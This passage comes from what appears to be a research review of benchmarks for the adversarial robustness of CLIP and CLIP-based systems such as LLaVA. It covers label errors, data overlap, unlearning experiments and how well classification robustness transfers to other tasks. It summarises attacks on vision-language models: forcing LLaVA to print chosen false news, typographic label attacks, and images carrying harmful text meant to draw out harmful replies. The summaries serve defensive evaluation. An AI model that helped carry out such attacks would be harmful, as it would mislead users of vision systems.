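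The four shifted versions of ImageNet also have label errors. Volkov and colleagues took the images on which two large models agreed, measured how often the shared answer contradicted the label, and subtracted the rate at which the same models were jointly wrong on the relabelled ImageNet. This gave at least 436 wrong labels among the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, 433 among the 7,500 of ImageNet-A, 456 among the 30,000 of ImageNet-R and 2,861 among the 50,889 of ImageNet-Sketch.

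These are lower bounds only if the two models share mistakes no more often on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators chose its pictures because they were difficult. The estimate is still a reason to be cautious about very low scores. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best defence classified 27 ImageNet-A pictures correctly under attack, and the set may contain 16 times as many wrong labels.

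### Food-101, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, DTD and EuroSAT

Label error rates vary too much between datasets for ImageNet's rate to be used as an estimate for the other five. Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets and found rates from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's doodles. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025) audited six in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*. Both audits include ImageNet, but neither includes Food-101, DTD, EuroSAT, Stanford Cars or FGVC-Aircraft.

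Most of the Food-101 test images in CoOp's split probably never went through the dataset creators' cleaning, and DTD images often have several correct labels. Because the DTD and FGVC-Aircraft test sets are small, 17 wrong labels are enough to move a score by one point on DTD, and 33 are enough on FGVC-Aircraft.

Auditing these datasets automatically would be hard. Pang and colleagues combined votes from four vision-language models, two error-detection methods and the original labels. The models sometimes output "snake" when the options included "sea snake", and they often didn't output "none" when no option fitted. A model that gives only the general term would be little help in checking whether a plane is a 737-300 or a 737-400. Human annotators wouldn't fully solve the problem either. In an earlier trial that Volkov and colleagues describe, GPT-4o's answers differed from those of trained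 annotators on a set of difficult images, and the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

### Did CLIP train on the test images?

Even in a zero-shot test, CLIP's training data may include some of the test images, because its training images and most of the test images came from the internet.

Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on 35 datasets and compared CLIP's accuracy with and without the images it flagged. Nine datasets had no detected overlap. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%, with a maximum of 21.5% on Country211. Removing the overlapping images rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

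At the median rate of 2.2%, copies of test images in CLIP's training data would raise its score only slightly. If CLIP classified all of the copied images correctly, rather than 60% of them, its accuracy would rise by 0.022 × 40, or about 0.9 points. Defences built on the same CLIP model start with the same advantage, so the copies are unlikely to affect their ranking much.

#### Similar pictures

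CLIP might also benefit from training pictures that closely resemble the test images without being copies. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They used LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's own training data. They measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine between their CLIP image vectors.

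Measured by near-copies, ImageNet-Sketch is closer to LAION than to ImageNet. LAION contains near-copies of 3.1% of the sketches, while ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of only 0.04%. For ImageNet's validation images, the figures are 0.14% in LAION and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set. Sketches are therefore a larger shift for a model trained on ImageNet than for one trained on web pictures.

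Accuracy also rises with similarity to the training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no very similar picture in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a near-copy. This doesn't prove that the similar pictures caused the difference, since objects that people draw often may also be easier to recognise.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP without the similar pictures. For each test picture t, they removed every LAION picture x that was closer to t than anything in ImageNet's training set:

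remove x if s(t, x) > max s(t, z), over all ImageNet training pictures z

Removing unusually close matches from LAION left the test set no closer to LAION than to ImageNet. Accuracy fell on some test sets but remained high overall, so close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's performance on them. This evidence is fairly strong because the experiment changed the training data instead of only observing it. But LAION still contained many other pictures of the same kinds of object.

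### Accuracy and the frequency of a concept

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) examines this broader familiarity. It compares how often a concept occurs in a model's training data with the model's zero-shot accuracy on that concept, for models trained on several datasets. The relationship is roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of occurrences)

Each tenfold increase in occurrences thus adds about the same number of points, b, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The main analysis leaves out concepts that never occur in the training data. In a supplementary check that includes them, their average accuracy is significantly lower than that of the other concepts.

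Frequency may not be the whole cause, because common things may also have clearer names or look more distinctive. But it could help explain why CLIP is much more accurate on Food-101 than on FGVC-Aircraft, since web captions probably name dishes far more often than aircraft variants.

When defences start from the same CLIP, its familiarity with the test classes mostly affects their absolute scores. CLIP classifies more images of familiar classes correctly before any attack, so every defence has more correct answers to preserve. Comparisons with a model trained from scratch on other web images, such as ΔCLIP, are less reliable because the two models may differ in their familiarity with the test classes as well as in their robustness.

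### What does "new" mean for a model that has seen the web?

The base-to-new protocol leaves the new classes out of prompt training, but CLIP's own training data may include them. When CoOp does worse on these classes than a hand-written prompt, it is losing part of an ability that CLIP already had.

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to make the classes new to CLIP as well. They used machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses a particular ability. Their method estimates how strongly the loss on a dataset depends on each weight θᵢ, a quantity called Fisher information, F. It does this for the dataset to forget and for a few datasets to retain, then shrinks the weights that matter mainly for the first:

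θᵢ → β · θᵢ if F_forget > α · F_retain, where β = min(λ · F_retain / F_forget, 1)

The settings α and λ control how many weights shrink and by how much. Kravets and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, one at a time, including Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft. They used five other datasets, including Food-101, DTD and EuroSAT, only to check that CLIP kept its other abilities. The weighted average score on those five fell by about three points at most.

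They then trained 13 existing few-shot methods, and one of their own called SEPRES, on the altered CLIP. The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning, with 16 labelled images per class except in the first row:

| Method | Stanford Cars, before / after | FGVC-Aircraft, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.5% / 1.1% | 24.8% / 0.9% |
| CoOp | 82.0% / 15.7% | 42.4% / 20.2% |
| MaPLe | 74.1% / 4.7% | 35.5% / 6.1% |
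| PromptSRC | 84.3% / 34.3% | 50.0% / 41.7% |
| SEPRES | 86.3% / 69.6% | 52.1% / 48.0% |

Averaged over all seven datasets and five training sizes, CoOp's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 15.4%. PromptSRC kept 83% of its accuracy on Aircraft but only 41% on Cars, perhaps because it relied less on CLIP's prior knowledge of aircraft, which was poor.

Some rankings also changed after unlearning. PromptSRC overtook CLIP-LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to CLIP's weights, but the two were within a point of each other both before and after. The change was clearer for TaskRes, which adds trained vectors to CLIP's final text vectors. It went from about four points behind MaPLe to two points ahead.

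#### Forgetting or damage?

Part of the drop may come from damage to the network. On Caltech101, with 16 images per class, six different methods all score between 17% and 18.2%, while SEPRES scores 94.8%. On Flowers102, the same six score between 48% and 50%, while SEPRES scores 97.6%. If the classes were merely unfamiliar, the six methods' scores would probably differ more.

Unlearning may instead have left the text encoder unable to produce distinct vectors for some classes, whatever the prompt. SEPRES could avoid this problem because it adds trained vectors after the text encoder has run. TaskRes does the same, and it also exceeds the limit on Caltech101, with 59.8%, but not on Flowers102.

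Kravets and colleagues checked their method by training small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet. They trained some without its dogs, birds or vehicles, and trained others on everything before making them unlearn one of those groups. Most few-shot methods did about equally badly on both kinds of model. But with 16 images per class, SEPRES scored 28.6% on birds when the model had never been trained on them and 56.4% when the model had unlearned them. Unlearning therefore seems to leave knowledge that some methods can recover, which makes it an imperfect substitute for leaving a class out of training. The experiment supports the claim that few-shot scores depend heavily on what CLIP has already learned, but the size of the drop in scores is unreliable.

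The unlearning experiment also shows why the base-to-new protocol can't test classes that are unfamiliar to CLIP. After unlearning, zero-shot CLIP is close to chance on both Cars and Aircraft because it no longer matches the class names to the right pictures. The protocol provides no labelled images of the new classes, so a learned prompt would have little besides their names to work with. Few-shot tests like those of Kravets and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying labelled examples of every class. A good base-to-new score, on clean or attacked images, means the prompt has preserved CLIP's existing knowledge of the new classes.

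## Do these scores predict robustness elsewhere?

These scores only partly predict robustness elsewhere. A defence that resists small pixel changes on these datasets will usually resist them in other systems built on the same image encoder. But the scores are a poor guide to robustness against fog, low contrast or misleading words in a picture, and small differences between them don't reliably show which method is more robust.

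### Other datasets

Adversarial training lowers an ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet, so one might expect it to do worse on other datasets too. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite. They trained networks on attacked ImageNet pictures, with a limit on the overall size of the change rather than on each pixel value, and adapted them to twelve other datasets. In one test they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its output. In the other they retrained the whole network. These are the clean accuracies on four of the datasets, with the standard network first and the robust one second:

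| Dataset | Frozen network | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 65.73% / 69.32% | 88.61% / 89.10% |
| Stanford Cars | 44.54% / 51.35% | 91.37% / 91.37% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 38.52% / 44.24% | 86.19% / 86.26% |
| DTD | 70.32% / 70.38% | 76.11% / 77.05% |

The frozen robust networks were more accurate than standard ones, or about level with them, on all twelve datasets, whereas adversarial fine-tuning lowers CLIP's accuracy nearly everywhere. The results may differ because Salman and colleagues trained a new classifier on labelled images from each dataset, which can adapt to whatever vectors the network produces, while zero-shot CLIP has to match fixed text vectors. CLIP also learned from far more than ImageNet, so fine-tuning can erase more of what it learned.

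The best training budget, ε, varied widely between datasets, from 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100 to roughly a tenth as much for the others. Salman and colleagues suspect that it depends on how fine the distinctions between classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in one pixel, by an amount δ. A network trained to ignore all changes smaller than ε can't distinguish them if δ is below ε. Salman and colleagues tested this idea by shrinking every picture to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail. The datasets then behaved much more alike, which supports the explanation. A single training budget is therefore unlikely to suit both aircraft variants and CIFAR-10's ten broad classes.

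In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. Among the networks above 70%, each extra point on ImageNet came with an extra 0.29 points on microscope images of proteins and 0.11 on photographs from wildlife cameras. On the other four datasets (eye scans, skin lesions, cassava leaves and EuroSAT), it came with 0.05 points or less.

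Every network above 60% on ImageNet got more than 98.5% of the EuroSAT patches right, so there was almost no room to improve. That doesn't explain the eye-scan results, where extra training data, larger pictures and stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures) raised the score but newer architectures didn't.

Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found consistent gains on twelve datasets, which include every dataset in this report except ImageNet and EuroSAT. Fang and colleagues point out that all twelve came from the web. ImageNet did too, so EuroSAT is the only dataset in this report that didn't. The study by Fang and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, so it isn't direct evidence about attacks, but it is a good reason to doubt that an average score on web photographs is much of a guide to robustness on medical scans.

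Neither study attacked the networks after adapting them. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, tested whether robustness itself carries over. They took image encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked pictures and fitted a linear map W from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's:

minimise (1/B) Σ ‖φ_c(xᵢ) − W φ_r(xᵢ)‖² over W

Here φ_c is CLIP's encoder, φ_r is the robust encoder, and the sum runs over B ImageNet images. The map lets the robust encoder classify images in new datasets using CLIP's text vectors for the class names.

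Under PGD-10 at 1/255, the encoders trained only on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images had less than 60% robust accuracy on every dataset. Two larger encoders, first trained on adversarially perturbed web images and their captions, reached between 40% and 85%. Because these two differ from the others in both size and training data, the test can't show how much each affected accuracy. The test used six datasets, including ImageNet but none of the other five covered here.

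### Captions and questions

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo are open systems from 2023 that describe pictures and answer questions about them. Both pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced that encoder with TeCoA or FARE without changing the rest of the system. They tested the systems on two captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets, attacking 500 pictures from each.

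Captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. Answers are scored by accuracy. The system scores below are averages of CIDEr and accuracy, so they are useful for comparing encoders but have no natural unit. All attacks have a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder and training budget | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, attacked |
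|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

The main benefit carries over. Undefended CLIP fails almost completely in all three settings, and all four robust encoders do far better.

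The order of TeCoA and FARE is less stable. With training at 2/255, TeCoA leads by 6.5 points in classification, but FARE leads by 1.1 in LLaVA. With training at 4/255, FARE leads in all three settings. Schlarmann and colleagues also ran attacks at 2/255, which makes four comparisons for each system. In five of the eight, the model that leads in classification also leads in the other system. Two of the three exceptions involve a half-point gap in classification, which is too small to be meaningful, but the third involves TeCoA's 6.5-point lead.

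FARE has an advantage here that classification doesn't fully measure. The layers that connect CLIP to the language model were trained on CLIP's original vectors, and FARE's training keeps its vectors close to those, so it has a higher clean score than TeCoA. In LLaVA, FARE trained at 2/255 keeps 28% of its clean score under attack and TeCoA keeps 31%, so FARE's higher score under attack comes from its higher clean score.

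Clean accuracy is the better predictor. In classification, it ranks the four encoders in the order FARE at 2/255, FARE at 4/255, TeCoA at 2/255 and TeCoA at 4/255. The order is exactly the same for clean scores in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for LLaVA's accuracy on science questions, and for a test of whether LLaVA reports objects that aren't in the picture. However, four encoders are a small sample.

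Robust accuracy can also make a system look more vulnerable to a particular attack than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA print an exact sentence, such as false financial news, using 10,000 attack steps per picture at 4/255. They succeeded every time with undefended CLIP, but in only 3 of 150 attempts with FARE trained at 2/255. That encoder's robust accuracy in classification is only 20.5%, so forcing one particular sentence is evidently much harder than causing some mistake.

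The shared encoder probably explains why classification results carry over at all. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to fool OpenFlamingo, and the same images cut LLaVA's score on one captioning dataset from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two systems have different language models. The images did not noticeably lower LLaVA's score when it used a FARE encoder.

A system with two encoders can lose this protection, because an attacker needs to fool only the weaker one. In 2025, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both a robust encoder and an undefended CLIP encoder. On one captioning dataset, it scored 18.1 under attack at 4/255, compared with 93.2 with the robust encoder alone.

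#### What the encoder learned from

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared more encoders in LLaVA-1.5. They retrained the connecting layers and the language model for each new encoder, so a new encoder no longer had to imitate CLIP. These are average caption scores, with the strongest of their attacks at 8/255:

| Encoder | Attacked pictures used in training | Clean | Attacked |
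|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | none | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE | ImageNet, starting from CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL-H | web pictures with captions, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | web pictures with captions | 100.0 | 44.2 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the encoders are the same size and only one had a final round of training on ImageNet classification. The encoder that had it scores 17 points lower here on clean pictures and 11 points lower under attack. Choosing the encoder that is most robust on ImageNet could therefore mean choosing the worse one for captions.

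Malik and colleagues argue that zero-shot robust accuracy, measured after fitting a linear map to CLIP, predicts which encoders will work well in LLaVA. This directly supports using classification as a test. The measure correctly separated AdvXL from encoders trained on ImageNet alone, but these groups are quite different and the gap between them is large. The comparison doesn't include the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which did best in LLaVA, so it doesn't show that the measure can rank the better candidates.

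Classification scores can also underrate a defence. Adding random noise to each picture hardly helped CLIP in Xing and colleagues' tests. The 2026 study found that in LLaVA with undefended CLIP, noise raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders. The improvement held when the attack averaged over several noisy copies, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. The two groups may have used different amounts of noise, which could explain much of the difference.

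TTC, the test-time defence, recognises attacked pictures by how little their vectors move under noise. In LLaVA, however, the vectors of attacked pictures moved more than those of clean ones. If this reversal comes from the kind of attack rather than the amount of noise, TTC's detection rule would fail there.

### Other kinds of disturbance

All the attacks discussed so far change many pixels slightly. Robustness to them is only weak evidence of robustness to several other kinds of image problems.

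#### Natural shifts

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet networks of the same architecture and found that robustness to natural shifts doesn't carry over to attacks. With the ResNet-50 architecture, CLIP scored 60.5% on the paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet-R, and the ordinary network scored 35.1%. But under an attack at 8/255 that uses only the model's output, CLIP scored 30.5% and the ordinary network 57.9%.

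Some of that second gap existed before the attack, because the ordinary network was already 16 points more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet. But CLIP was also much easier to fool, as the typical change needed to flip its answer was about a ninth as large. Learned prompts made little difference to any of this. Wang and colleagues think this is because the image encoder matters far more than the text around the class names.

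The reverse doesn't hold either. Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet costs CLIP accuracy on drawings and difficult photographs.

#### Fog, blur and compression

In 2025, Malik and colleagues measured how far LLaVA's caption scores fell as they increased each of 15 corruptions from the mildest level to the most severe. The robust ViT-G in this table is one of the large encoders trained first on adversarially attacked web images and then on ImageNet.

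| Corruption | Undefended CLIP | FARE | Robust ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 25% |
| Motion blur | 22% | 61% | 40% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 28% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 2% |

FARE was more robust than undefended CLIP on only two of the 15 corruptions, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, while ViT-G was more robust on five. The paper attributes FARE's weaker results to fine-tuning that damaged CLIP's general abilities, and ViT-G's better results are consistent with that explanation.

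Fog and low contrast may be especially harmful because they reduce the whole picture to a narrow range of brightness, leaving only small differences that a robust encoder has learned to ignore. JPEG compression keeps the main contrasts and adds small errors, which are much closer to what the encoder trained against. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

#### Words in the picture

CLIP learned to match images with text, and it can recognize words that appear in images. If someone attaches a label with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. This is called a typographic attack, and it requires no access to the model and no computation. It also falls outside the usual perturbation budget, because black letters on a white label change a few pixels by almost the full range.

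Wang and colleagues built a test by writing the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet validation picture. They report that CLIP's performance dropped by an average of 34.7%, and found it much more vulnerable than ordinary ImageNet networks, which have never learned what the words mean.

Adversarial fine-tuning doesn't seem to fix this, since the fine-tuned versions of CLIP that Jia and colleagues tested did worse than ordinary CLIP on pictures of this kind.

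One result appears to point the other way. The 2025 LLaVA study also tested an attack that tries to get harmful replies by putting harmful text into a picture and adding a generated image. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with undefended CLIP, 56% with FARE and 48% with the robust ViT-G. The paper counts this as better robustness, but FARE and ViT-G are also worse at reading. On questions about text in ordinary pictures, LLaVA's accuracy was 44% with CLIP, 33% with FARE and 24% with ViT-G. The attack may therefore succeed less often with these encoders because they can't read the harmful text as well.

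#### Changes to the text

Making CLIP's image encoder robust does not protect it against attacks on text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to sort news stories by topic while an attacker changed one character in each story. Undefended CLIP classified 44.7% correctly, compared with 44.5% with a FARE image encoder and 60.1% with a text encoder trained on attacked sentences.

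### Newer encoders

Most of the defence papers covered here still use the CLIP encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. Chen and colleagues (2026) list successors such as SigLIP, MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP but focus on CLIP because it is the standard choice. Using CLIP makes new results easy to compare with older ones, but it also means that a ranking may depend on CLIP's peculiarities.

FARE's training method does work on other encoders. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied it to two larger ones from OpenCLIP, with a training budget of 2/255. These are their ImageNet accuracies, attacked at the same budget:

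| Encoder | Undefended, clean | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 76.8% | 48.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 73.8% | 41.8% |

The encoder with the highest accuracy before training ended up the least robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this could be because they trained it with smaller batches of images. They didn't train the same encoders with TeCoA, so the experiment can't show whether FARE would still do better than TeCoA.

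There is more evidence for models trained on attacked web pictures. Wang and colleagues, who built ΔCLIP, also trained a version of LLaVA around it. In their tests, this version scored close to ordinary LLaVA on clean pictures, while versions with TeCoA and FARE lost much more. ΔCLIP's lead over TeCoA and FARE on classification therefore carried over to another task, and a different group's results with AdvXLCLIP are consistent with this.

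Even the 2026 study used LLaVA-1.5 with a seven-billion-parameter language model. None of these experiments tested the much larger commercial systems of 2026, whose image encoders may be quite different.

### The case for a cheap shared test

A test can be useful for comparing methods even if it is a poor predictor of performance in real use. Fang and colleagues criticize the focus on ImageNet but grant that a common task gives researchers controlled conditions. They also note that ImageNet's most important early lesson, that large convolutional networks trained on graphics cards work very well, carried over to other vision tasks.

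Another strong argument for testing on these datasets is that it takes much less compute. Schlarmann and colleagues' attempts to make LLaVA print chosen sentences took 10,000 steps for each of 150 combinations of picture and sentence. That is 1.5 million steps through a system with billions of parameters, for one encoder at one perturbation budget. A 100-step attack on all of DTD takes about a ninth as many steps, and runs them through CLIP alone. A researcher with twenty ideas could easily test them all on DTD, but couldn't run the LLaVA attack on every one.

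Testing on classification works well for finding large effects. It would have shown that undefended CLIP fails almost completely under attack, and that training on attacked web pictures beats training on ImageNet alone. It is less useful for choosing between TeCoA and FARE, because one led by several points in classification but the other led in LLaVA. It may also lead researchers to discard a good idea, as the results for random noise suggest.

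The argument is weakest when a paper tests only classification and claims broader robustness from the results. Someone who wants a robust captioning system can use classification scores to narrow twenty encoders down to three or four, but should then run adversarial attacks on those encoders within the captioning system and test them on foggy images.
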